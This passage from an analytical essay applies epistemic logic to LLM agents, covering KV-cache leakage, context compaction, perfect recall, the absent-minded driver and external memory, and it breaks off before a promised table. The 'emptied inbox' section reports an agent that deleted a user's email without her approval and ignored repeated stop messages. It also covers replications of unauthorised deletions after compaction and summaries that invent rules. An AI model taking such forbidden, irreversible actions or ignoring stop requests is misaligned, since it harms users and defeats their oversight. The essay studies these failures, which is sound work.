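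During development, researchers noticed that the model sometimes repeated information from before the stored segment. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 100 common American and Japanese surnames. For each surname, they processed a prompt that first gave it as the user's name and then continued with a document. They kept only the cache entries for the segment containing the document, reused them in a new request without the name, and asked the model for the user's name.

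The model produced the right surname in at least one of three attempts for 35 of the 100 names. When Ikeda and colleagues built the cache without a name in front of the document, they observed no leaks. The original prompt asked the model to recall the name, which may have made leaks more likely than in ordinary use. They now create document caches in separate requests that contain nothing from any user.

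An investigator who had only the text of the new request would conclude that the agent could not have known the name. That is correct if the state is defined as the text, but the model's answers show that this text was not its whole state, which also included information from an earlier request.

Reusing stored entries can also make information harder to use. In tests by Ikeda and colleagues, reuse did not lower the model's score on questions about a single research paper, but it lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.50 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The server had computed the stored entries from the documents' words, but without the text that now came before them.

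### Hiding an old record without removing its effects

Sometimes a record in the cache goes out of date. Reprocessing everything after it takes a lot of computation. It takes less to *mask* the record's entries, so that later tokens can't attend to them. The entries that follow the record stay as they are, although the server computed them while the record was still visible.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what those later entries retain in *Positions Are Not Facts*. In one of their examples, the early records state that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update, invented for the test, names Stanton as the creator. The model must then say who employs the creator now, and who employed the creator according to the earlier records. Masking the old creator record leaves both companies' names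 visible but hides the link from Abe Sapien to Mignola.

The researchers used 600 such cases. After masking the old records, they left the later entries alone, moved them together to close the gap, or recomputed them with the old records hidden and all positions unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the questions about the past.

| Model | Nothing masked | Masked | Masked, later entries moved | Masked, later entries recomputed |
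|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 44.8 |

Recomputing the later entries lowered performance by between 19.8 and 41.3 percentage points, while moving them made almost no difference. With both masking and recomputing, the model has the same weights and can attend to the same tokens at the same positions. The two conditions differ only in how the later entries were computed.

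The retained information sometimes reduced accuracy. On questions about the present, recomputing raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B from 86.3 to 93.7 per cent and that of Qwen3 32B from 84.2 to 95.7 per cent. The old entries had evidently biased these models towards the superseded facts.

Later entries do not preserve everything, either. In another task, an early record gave a duration of 12 hours, and an update changed the number to 18 but referred back to the earlier record for the unit. When Zhou and colleagues masked the whole old record, Qwen3 models often left out the unit or wrote only "units". When the researchers masked only the old number, all eight models they tested gave complete answers every time.

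So an agent may have had information from a passage even if the log records that passage as masked. To check, an investigator would have to run the agent with different passages behind the same mask and compare the results.

### Saving a cache for the next session

A server could also save the cache to disk when a session ends and load it months later. Kfir and Kfir propose this as a long-term memory for personal assistants. They would store both the text and the cache of every session, and load the cache when the user asks about something from the past.

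In exact arithmetic, loading a saved cache and adding a question is equivalent to rereading the old session with the question added, but only if the complete opening text, the weights and the attention rules are unchanged and the new tokens continue the old position numbers. The server must also restore the cache unaltered, because compressing the numbers or dropping entries to save space produces a different state.

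When these conditions hold, the saved cache gives the agent no knowledge beyond what the saved text would. Kfir and Kfir therefore treat the text as the real memory and the cache as a way to save time, so the system can delete the cache whenever it needs the space. They estimate that a user who produces 30,000 tokens a day would generate between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes of cache a year, depending on the model, compared with about 49 megabytes of text. They have not yet built or measured the system.

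In their basic design, the model reads each session's cache separately. If Monday's session establishes that the production server is the one in Frankfurt, and Tuesday's that server A is in Frankfurt, the model can't infer from either cache alone that server A is the production server. It can do so only after the program combines the results of the two readings.

### A cache written by one model and read by another

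A saved cache may outlast the model that computed it. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tests what happens when a model continues from a cache computed by another version with the same architecture and size but different weights.

The text was a long list of keys with their values, and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0 per cent with its own cache. With a cache from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has had that training, the base model scored 91.15 per cent on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

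The base model's own cache may still have contained the values. With that cache, the base model typically restated the question, but the scoring rule required the response to begin with the right value. The other model's cache evidently carried the effect of the instruction as well as the list, which changed how the base model responded.

Other pairs gave mixed results. On texts of 32,000 tokens, a later version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 25.52 to 31.25 per cent with its predecessor's cache, while an updated Qwen3 model's score fell from 55.21 to 13.02 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also found that Qwen3 8B's score fell from 84.2 to 76.2 per cent when it used its base version's cache, even though the first token of each answer was the same.

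In these tests, the answering model's behaviour changes with the origin of the cache, even though the text and the model's weights stay the same. The text still determines the cache if every run uses the same pair of models. But if the cache can come from different models in different runs, the state has to include either the cache itself or a record of which model produced it. An investigator would need the weights of both models to replay such a run from the text.

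### Whether the model meant to say a word

Researchers can also separate the cache from the text deliberately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers *prefilled* a model's reply by writing a word that did not fit the conversation and presenting it as the model's own output. When they asked the model whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident.

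In other trials, the researchers also added a pattern representing the prefilled word to the activations at tokens before the reply. The model then more often accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the change must have reached the model's answer through the keys and values of the earlier tokens.

If the run space includes such interventions, the text is too coarse to serve as the state, because the answer depends on a change that doesn't appear in the text. Without them, the text determines the cache, and an investigator can't tell from the answer alone whether the model drew on its earlier processing or made a new judgement about whether the word fitted. The intervention is some evidence that the model drew on its earlier processing, but it may have worked much as an earlier mention of the word would have, by making the word seem to belong in the conversation.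 The experiment shows that the model's account of what it meant depends on values stored before the reply, but it doesn't show that those values record an intention.

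## Truncation, summaries and the loss of perfect recall

In the server example, the agent knows that the production server is A as long as the scaffold only adds text to the window. This is true whether we define the agent's state as the text, the exact activations or the cache. On long jobs, the scaffold has to remove text. Whether the agent then loses knowledge depends on how much of its past can still be determined from the remaining text.

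### The definition of perfect recall

Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, start from the agent's *local-state sequence*. At a point (r, n), this is the list of local states the agent has passed through in run r up to time n, with consecutive repetitions removed. An agent that is in state s at times 0 and 1, u at time 2, and s again at times 3 and 4 has the sequence s, u, s at time 4.

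An agent has *perfect recall* if, whenever it has the same local state at two points, it also has the same local-state sequence at both. Its present state then determines the sequence of states before it. The sequence lists a state only once however long the agent stays in it, so the definition doesn't require a clock. An agent may have forgotten nothing and still be unable to tell whether it has been in a state for a minute or an hour.

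Halpern and colleagues show that several other conditions are equivalent to this one, including the following:

If the agent cannot distinguish (r, n) from (r′, n′) and k ≤ n, then for some k′ ≤ n′ it also cannot distinguish the points (r, k) and (r′, k′).

Less formally, once the agent has ruled out run r′, it can still rule it out at every later time.

This guarantees that the agent keeps what it learns about the server. Let p be a fact that does not change truth value during a run, such as "the production server is A". Suppose the agent knows p at (r, k), and let (r, n) be any later point. Let (r′, n′) be any point with the same local state as (r, n). By the condition above, r′ contains a point (r′, k′) that the agent could not distinguish from (r, k). Since the agent knew p at (r, k), p is true at (r′, k′) and therefore throughout r′. So p is true at every point with the same local state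 as (r, n), and the agent still knows it.

The guarantee doesn't cover everything. *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (Witzel, 2010) gives the example "I know that I don't know p", which an agent has to give up when it learns p.

### Adding text and removing it

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, write one step of an ordinary agent as

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ‖ (aₜ, oₜ)

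where the new state is the old text with the agent's latest action and its result joined to the end. If we let time advance one token at a time, the local-state sequence is just the list of the text's opening stretches, so the text determines it. If the scaffold adds whole messages, the text still determines the list, provided that the markers between messages show where each addition began. An agent whose context only grows therefore has perfect recall.

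A scaffold that edits the context follows some other rule, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). Perfect recall fails as soon as F turns two different states into the same third state, because that third state then has two possible pasts. All the usual ways of shortening a context can do this:

- Dropping the oldest tokens makes two windows identical if they differed only in their first message.
- Deleting reasoning text does the same if an agent worked out in one run that a disk was failing and in another that it was healthy, but wrote only "Check complete" in both.
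- Compaction does it whenever two histories lead to the same summary.

Each of these operations can leave perfect recall intact, for instance when the removed text is the same in every run or a later passage repeats it. An agent can also lose perfect recall over something trivial, such as which of two files it opened first, and still know which server is in production. When perfect recall fails, the agent is no longer guaranteed to remember everything it once knew, but it may still remember any particular fact, so an investigator has to check each one separately.

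### Why finitely many states are not enough

If an agent has perfect recall, each local state determines the sequence of local states that led to it, so an agent with N possible local states can have at most N different sequences across all its possible runs. If jobs can go on indefinitely and their messages can vary, more than N sequences occur. Two of them must then end in the same state, so the agent can't have perfect recall. Halpern and colleagues remark that perfect recall generally requires an unbounded number of local states.

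One long run is enough to show this. If an agent with N possible states changes state N times, its local-state sequence has N + 1 entries, so some state appears at least twice. The sequence is longer at the second appearance than at the first, so the same state occurs after two different sequences.

For a language model, N is finite but enormous. A window of a million tokens, at 17 bits per token, can hold about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes. Magarshak estimates that fluent English carries only about 4 bits per token, so an ideal code could pack about four windows of English into one. A summary in ordinary prose can't use this spare capacity, because its tokens also carry only about 4 bits each. If it is a tenth as long as the text it replaces, it can preserve roughly a tenth of the information. A summary can probably preserve a somewhat larger share of a transcript full of repeated tool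 output, because the repetition adds little information.

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern treats imperfect recall as normal for people and computers, since both have limited resources. Designers sometimes want imperfect recall. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable candidates. They also point out that an agent being tested in a simulation must forget earlier tests to remain unable to tell simulation from reality.

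### The server example after the message has gone

Suppose first that the scaffold passes the model only the last 50,000 tokens. The agent knows that the server is A until the early message drops out of this window. After that, it no longer knows, because the same remaining text also occurs in a run where the server is B. (A rolling cache can retain traces of the message for longer, but here the model processes the remaining text from scratch.) If the agent correctly writes the server's name while the message is still in the window, it keeps its knowledge until that later mention drops out too.

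If the scaffold replaces the history with a summary that correctly names the production server in every run, the words "the production server is A" appear only in runs where that is true. In those runs the agent knows that A is the production server, even though the original message is gone and perfect recall has probably failed.

The summary need not contain the server's name. If it contains only the next step, "restart the machine in rack 4", and the agent plans that step only when the server is A, the agent still knows that the server is A. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a similar case, in which an officer can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it whether to fire. If the summariser always keeps the name B but sometimes leaves out A, a summary with no name also shows that the server is A.

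Finally, suppose the summariser sometimes gets the name wrong. The run space then contains a run in which the server is B, but the summary names A and the rest of the text is the same as in some run where the server is A. In the run where the server is A, the agent reads "the production server is A", which is true, but it doesn't know this because it reads the same text in the run where the server is B.

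| What the scaffold keeps | What the agent reads in the A run | Does the same text occur in a B run? | Knows the server is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last 50,000 tokens | no name | yes | no |
| A summary that is always accurate | "The production server is A" | no | yes |
| A summary that may be wrong | "The production server is A" | yes | no |

The agent in the A run reads the same true sentence with either kind of summary, so the verdicts differ only because of what the summariser might have written in other runs.

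Under this standard, an agent knows nothing it has read in a summary if the run space includes every conceivable error, since any text could be wrong. But the server example already treats the operator's message as always correct, and an investigator can treat a summariser the same way if there is good reason to. Without such a reason, it is more useful to ask how probable a fact in the summary is given the agent's state.

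For example, suppose A and B are equally likely and each compaction swaps the name with probability ε, independently of the others. After n compactions, the name in the summary is right with probability

½(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.99 after one compaction, 0.91 after ten and 0.78 after 28. The errors accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one, and the original message is no longer there to check against.

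### The emptied inbox

Fortune (2026) reported in February that an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers, had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explained that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait.

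The press reports rest on Yue's own account, and she was not certain of the cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed one. Simon Willison also describes screenshots in which she tells the agent to stop three times within a few minutes while it carries on. Those messages were new, so the loss of an old instruction through compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored them.

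Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had put the rule back in the context window, so the reply isn't evidence that the rule was there while the agent was deleting her email.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user asked it for suggestions and told it not to act yet. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message that prompted it to carry on but did not authorise any deletion.

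| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 (37%) in which the summary dropped the instruction. The gap is large, although the sessions are not fully independent because they combine 20 random seeds with five continuation messages.

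Lost information can't explain the 13 sessions in which the agent deleted emails even though the user had just restated the instruction. Before compaction, the agent had the same instruction in its context window and never broke it. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary also turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam email. This false description may have led the agent to break the restated rule, although the prompt to carry on may also have contributed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes a related fault, in which the summaries agents write for their own later use contain rules with no basis in the original conversation.

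### What compaction tends to lose

Wang and colleagues also measured the loss more systematically, using 15 standing instructions that limit how an agent works. They inserted each instruction into 50 long chat contexts, 50 tool-use contexts and 50 research contexts. On average, the compactors kept 17 per cent of the instructions. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none.

Retention depended heavily on the length of the history. In the tool-use setting, it was about 90 per cent for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as they grew to 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. The choice of model had a less consistent effect. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of instructions in its best condition and 6.7 per cent in its worst.

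In the chat and tool-use settings, the researchers built the long contexts by joining shorter ones. A summariser could reasonably have judged an instruction from one conversation irrelevant to the next, so those figures may overstate the problem. But the loss also appeared with 126 instructions that people had written in real GitHub issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of them. The last-five-turns method kept 17.5 per cent, a higher share than it kept of the inserted instructions, and Wang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked. The agent in the server example does the same when it writes the name again before the original message leaves the context.

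A separate program that extracted the standing instructions and attached them to each summary raised retention above 90 per cent in the three main settings. The instructions would easily have fitted, so most of the loss comes from how compactors select what to keep.

More capable models lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, two GPT-5 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on jobs that take hours. One benchmark asks the agent to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: it must not copy the original, use the internet or derive its version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

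This had little visible effect on the agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, performed about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, whereas the rules existed only in the deleted text. In transcripts of real user sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work or what to leave alone as descriptions of what to build. The study ran each task only twice per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects on performance.

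*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found a much larger effect on performance. It starts from tasks that a model reliably completes and has various models compact the context to a tenth of its length. The success rate then fell to between 46.0 and 68.5 per cent, depending on which model wrote the summary, with an average of 56.7. The two studies may differ because more of what the agent needed in these tasks existed only in the text, or because they shortened the text by different amounts.

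The effect of deleting old reasoning varies by model. When Salle and colleagues deleted it before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. Removing text can also help. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29 per cent.

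### Models that delete their own text

In all these cases the scaffold or a summariser chose what to remove. Liu and colleagues trained models, which they call StateLM, to make this choice themselves. The model reads a section of a long document, writes the important points in a notebook, and then calls a tool named deleteContext to remove both the section and the message in which it wrote the note. A short stub replaces each deleted message.

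On BrowseComp-Plus, a test that requires research across many documents, StateLM models answered up to 52 per cent of questions correctly, against around 5 per cent for standard models. On questions about long documents, they gained 5 to 12 points while using a quarter as much active context. Part of this success comes from the notebook, which the model can still consult after the deletion.

If the state is the text in the window, a stub leaves the agent with a record that it deleted something, but possibly not of what it deleted. If the oldest tokens are dropped without a stub, the agent may have no record that anything is missing.

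### The absent-minded driver

The counting argument showed that an agent with finitely many states must eventually return to a state it has been in before. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) calls such a repeat *absentmindedness* when the agent has to choose an action at both points of the same run and can't tell them apart.

Their example is a driver who has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and passing both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

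A driver who always does the same thing in the same state never gets home. If he always exits he earns 0, and if he always continues he earns 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p each time, he reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a forgetful agent can do better by randomising than by following any fixed plan only if it is absent-minded, meaning that it can return to the same decision state. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent amounts to maximising a polynomial like the one above but with many variables, which is NP-hard in general.

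The example becomes puzzling when the driver reconsiders at an exit. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so it seems natural for him to believe that he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he now picks a new p for the rest of the drive, the best choice is 1/3. He therefore wants to abandon a plan that was optimal when he set out, although he has learned nothing unexpected.

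In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein describe several possible solutions. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver controls only his present action and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Exiting now is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. Another approach assumes that whatever he chooses now will also govern his later choice. The only plan he would then never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan earns about 1.19, less than the original. Piccione and Rubinstein decline to name one correct answer.

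The situation of a language model with fixed weights is closer to the one Aumann, Hart and Perry describe, because the token it samples on one call does not change its probabilities when the same text recurs.

### When a forgetful agent's plan gives away its past

In game theory, an *information set* is a set of decision points that a player can't tell apart. Joseph Halpern has objected that information sets can misdescribe what a forgetful agent knows. Halpern and Pass (2016) explain the objection in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, using a game from Piccione and Rubinstein.

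A fair coin sends the agent left or right, and the agent sees which. It can stop and take a payoff of 2, or go on. If it goes on, it forgets which way it went and has to guess.

| Direction | Payoff for stopping | Payoff for guessing left | Payoff for guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop after going left, go on after going right, and always guess right. It earns 3 on average. But once the coin has sent the agent left, stopping earns 2, whereas going on and guessing left would earn 3, so the agent would like to change its plan. If it changes its plan only in this case, it will guess left after going left and right after going right. Yet the game puts both guesses in the same information set, where the agent is supposed to make the same choice.

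Halpern argues that an agent that remembers which plan it is following can work out which way it went. The information set leaves out the agent's knowledge of its plan, so it is too coarse to be the agent's state.

Whether the objection applies to a language model agent depends on what remains after text is lost. If the agent writes its new plan into the summary, the plan is part of the text, so the two situations can be told apart. If the scaffold instead stores a setting that the model never reads, such as which of two system prompts to use on the next call, then the text just before that call misdescribes the state of the agent as a whole. If only an identical text remains, the agent can't keep a new plan, and the information set describes its knowledge correctly.

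### Agents that return to the same state

Suppose a scaffold starts a maintenance agent twice in one night with the same text. At the first start, a backup is still running, and restarting the server would ruin it, for a payoff of 0. At the second, the backup has finished and the server needs a restart, which has a payoff of 4. If the agent declines both times, an engineer deals with it in the morning, for a payoff of 1. This agent faces the same problem as the absent-minded driver. If it always chooses its most probable output, it makes the same choice both times, so it can't decline at the first start and restart the server at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external device that would help the driver keep count, but a real agent could leave itself a note.

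When an agent repeats a failing command, its state usually changes with each attempt, because the text grows longer and the earlier attempts remain visible. With a sliding window, however, copies of the same command and error can fill the whole window. The text is then identical after each attempt, and the agent can't know how many times it has tried. If it also always picks the most probable token, it will repeat the command until something outside it changes.

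Exact repetition is otherwise rare, because a timestamp or a differently worded summary is enough to make two states different. But an agent can be unsure how far along it is even if no state repeats within a run, because the same summary might follow the first compaction in one run and the fifth in another. Halpern argues that the trouble in puzzles of this kind comes more from the agent not knowing what time it is than from forgetting.

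Whether the driver has perfect recall depends on the definition. Halpern and colleagues' definition ignores the repetition of an unchanged state, so he has perfect recall if his state doesn't change between the two exits. He lacks it under Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, which also counts the action he took at the first exit. A restarted language model agent lacks perfect recall under both definitions, because its text grows and then shrinks again between the two starts.

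A model may not recognize the traces that compaction leaves. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) compacted an agent's context after a single message and asked whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said no. It correctly described the summary in its window but claimed that the system had supplied it as a briefing at the start of the conversation.

Whether this agent knew that compaction had happened depends on the run space. If a summary with that label can appear only after compaction, the agent knew and gave a wrong answer. If some scaffolds also put such summaries at the start of a conversation, it did not know. Waites then added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, and the same model answered correctly. This was a single informal test. The same remedy works for the maintenance agent. If the scaffold numbers each start in the prompt,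 the two starts are different local states, and the agent knows which one it is in.

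## External memory and tools as part of the state

Text that the scaffold removes from the window may still exist elsewhere. In the server example, suppose the agent wrote "production: A" in a notes file near the start of the job and has not opened the file since. The scaffold has now dropped the operator's message and every later mention of the name. If the operator asks which server is in production, whether the agent knows the answer depends on whether the file is part of its local state.

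### How stored text reaches the model

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes an agent's choice of action as

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

where xₜ is the latest input, Mₜ is everything in memory, gₜ stands for the agent's current goals, and π is the model's way of choosing. R is the step that reads from memory. Stored text can affect the action only if R returns it.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, describe several ways in which coding agents carry out this step:

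- The scaffold inserts some files in full before the agent starts, such as a file of standing rules. It inserts the rules for a subfolder only when the agent uses a file in that folder.
- A search program compares the current question with stored passages, usually by turning both into vectors, and inserts the passages that are most similar.
- The model opens a file with a tool call. With *skills*, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of task, the scaffold inserts only a name and a description, and the model fetches the rest if it judges the skill relevant.

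Text stored in external memory does not always reach the context window. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ignores rule files named AGENTS.md. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it followed three particular rules in every run when the file was named CLAUDE.md, and in no run when the same file was named AGENTS.md. They also tested three memory products on 48 tasks that drew on 19 shared work histories. The best product delivered 79 per cent of the histories to every related task on the first search, and the worst delivered 58 per cent. Some tasks never received their history.

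### The notes file outside or inside the state

We can count the file as part of the agent's surroundings and only the text in its window as its local state, which we'll call the *environment model*. Before the agent opens the file, its window is the same as in a matching run where the server is B, so it does not know that the server is A. Opening the file adds "production: A" to the window. If the note is accurate in every run, that text never appears in a run where the server is B, so the agent now knows that the server is A. If the window already said that the notes file names the production server, the agent may have known where to look before it opened the file.

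In the *storage model*, the local state is the window text plus the current contents of the file. The file contains A in the A run and B in the matching B run, so the two states differ. The agent therefore counts as knowing the answer as soon as the operator asks. This holds even if nothing in the window mentions the file and the model would never look for it.

These models differ in whether opening the file counts as an observation or as recall. The text in the window, together with whatever the agent reads later, determines the probabilities of the agent's later outputs. If the note in the file counts as something the agent reads later, the window is sufficient as the state. If opening the file is a step inside the agent, two runs with identical windows can produce different answers, "A" and "B", with no new observation in between, so the window is too coarse to be the state.

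The logic of knowledge doesn't settle where an agent ends and its environment begins. Halpern, Moses and Vardi say in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that the division depends on the system under analysis. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat the boundary as a design choice that affects performance, and take no position on where the mind ends.

### What the agent's own procedure would find

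A third option, the *procedure model*, keeps the file in the local state but counts only what the agent would actually get out of it. It relies on the definition of *algorithmic knowledge* by Halpern and colleagues. They split the local state into data ℓ and an algorithm A, which the agent uses to compute what it knows. Given a statement φ and the data, A returns one of three answers. "Yes" means that the agent knows φ, "No" means that it does not know φ (which does not make φ false), and "?" means that it can't tell. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ exactly when

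A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

Encryption shows how algorithmic knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. An encrypted message contains all the information about its original text, so under the usual definition even an eavesdropper without the key knows what it says. Only someone with the key has a practical algorithm for reading it, so only that person has algorithmic knowledge of the text. Similarly, an agent that reads a 600-digit product of two primes but cannot find the factors knows them only under the usual definition.

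The algorithm an agent uses to answer a question has to be part of its state. For any statement, one of two trivial programs, "always answer Yes" and "always answer No", gives the right answer about whether it is true. But an agent that can run both doesn't know the answer if it can't tell which one to use.

The definition allows A to answer "Yes" wrongly, so algorithmic knowledge on its own is a kind of belief. Halpern and colleagues call A *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when the agent knows φ in the ordinary sense, and "No" only when the agent does not. An algorithm that always returns "?" is sound but useless. Algorithmic knowledge also doesn't have to be closed under logical consequence, since an agent can compute p and "p implies q" without computing q.

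For a language model agent, ℓ can be the window text and the stored text. A can be a procedure that asks the agent the question, allows it a fixed number of tool calls, and records its answer. A needs a limit like this because Halpern and colleagues require it to finish within one step of the run. Longer computations have to be spread over several states.

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the definition in two ways that suit these agents. It lets the algorithm consult the outside world, as a robot does with a distance sensor, and make random choices. A "Yes" from a randomised algorithm is evidence for φ, but the probability of φ after the answer also depends on its probability before. Suppose the procedure answers "Yes, it is A" in 95 per cent of A runs and 5 per cent of B runs. A "Yes" then makes A 95 per cent probable if A and B were equally likely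 beforehand, but only about 16 per cent probable if just one run in a hundred is an A run.

Moses had proposed a more generous test in 1988. As *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes it, an agent passes if some algorithm of a given class, such as those that run in polynomial time, could compute the knowledge. If the server's name is always on line 40 of the ninth file, the agent passes even if it would never look there, because an algorithm that reads that line is very fast. Under the procedure model, the agent passes only if it would read the line.

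### Unread, altered and outdated notes

The table gives the verdicts in an A run at the moment the operator asks, before the agent has made any tool call.

| The note | Environment model | Storage model | Procedure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate, and the agent would open it if asked | does not know until it opens the file | knows | knows |
| Always accurate, but the agent would not find it within its budget | does not know | knows | does not know |
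| Another program sometimes swaps the names; here it has not | does not know, even after opening the file | does not know | answers "A" without knowing it |
| Another program has swapped the names here | does not know, even after opening the file | does not know | answers "B", which is false |

Reading a note that another program may have changed doesn't give the agent knowledge, however good the agent's procedure is. The same was true of the corrupted notes file considered earlier.

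Under the storage model, another program can take knowledge away from the agent without the agent noticing. Suppose the program that may swap the names runs only at midnight, and the agent's state includes the time. The agent knows that the server is A until midnight, then stops knowing it, even if the program leaves this file unchanged.

A note can also become false when the world changes. If the operators move their customers from A to B halfway through the job, an old note that A is in production shows at most that this was true when the agent wrote it. Outdated text can be worse than none. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents on tasks using the software library Torch, the agents passed 75.6 per cent with documentation for the right version, 71.1 per cent with no documentation and 37.8 per cent with documentation for other versions only. For another library, Matplotlib, the corresponding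 figures were 65.9, 58.7 and 52.7 per cent.

Delays in writing to memory have a similar effect. In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) replayed a series of sessions that began five seconds apart. Five memory systems that use a language model to process each session before storing it fell behind, so later sessions searched a store that did not yet contain the earlier results.

If two agents use the same notes file and the storage model puts its contents in both their local states, any fact that the file settles is common knowledge between them, even if neither has opened the file since the other wrote in it. Every point that either agent can't distinguish from the actual one has the same file contents, and so does every point reachable by a chain of such steps, even if the steps alternate between the agents. The fact is therefore true at all these points, as common knowledge requires.

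### Experiments with facts that no longer fit in the window

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, tested what a store recovers after facts have left the window. In a six-turn conversation about planning a trip, the user stated five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, during the first three turns. The model could see only the last four messages. At the end, the user asked the model to list all five. The table gives the average number listed over five runs.

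| Model | No store | Restates the facts in every reply | Store | Store that rejects duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The researchers chose a window short enough that the facts would drop out before the question, so the zeros do not measure the models' ability. Telling the models that their window was short made no difference. In a separate simulation without a language model, failure began exactly when the facts spanned more turns than the window held.

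The ordinary store held every fact the agents left out, so their errors came from retrieving facts. An agent that could no longer see its earlier saves often saved the same fact again in different words. It then searched the store once, at the end, and received at most eight entries, several of which repeated each other. In all 20 runs, the reply listed exactly the requirements that appeared in those entries. When a program silently rejected near-duplicates, 18 of 20 runs were perfect. In a later repeat, GPT-5 nano did worse because in some runs it saved the facts but never searched for them.

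Assuming the saved facts are accurate, an agent with the ordinary store knows none of the five facts just before the search under the environment model, and all five under the storage model. Under the procedure model, it knows between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, depending on the language model.

Restating the facts in every reply worked perfectly because it kept them in the context window, but the agent had to write the same text each time. Over 25 turns, restating cost 23 to 58 per cent more than having no memory. The store that rejects duplicates cost up to 26 per cent more than having no memory, but it cost less than restating on every model.

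Khan and Lipizzi also varied the store's speed without changing its contents. An agent worked through 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones. Before each investigation, a program checked the store for a match, but it could spend only 100 milliseconds per turn on these checks. The table shows how many duplicates the agent investigated again.

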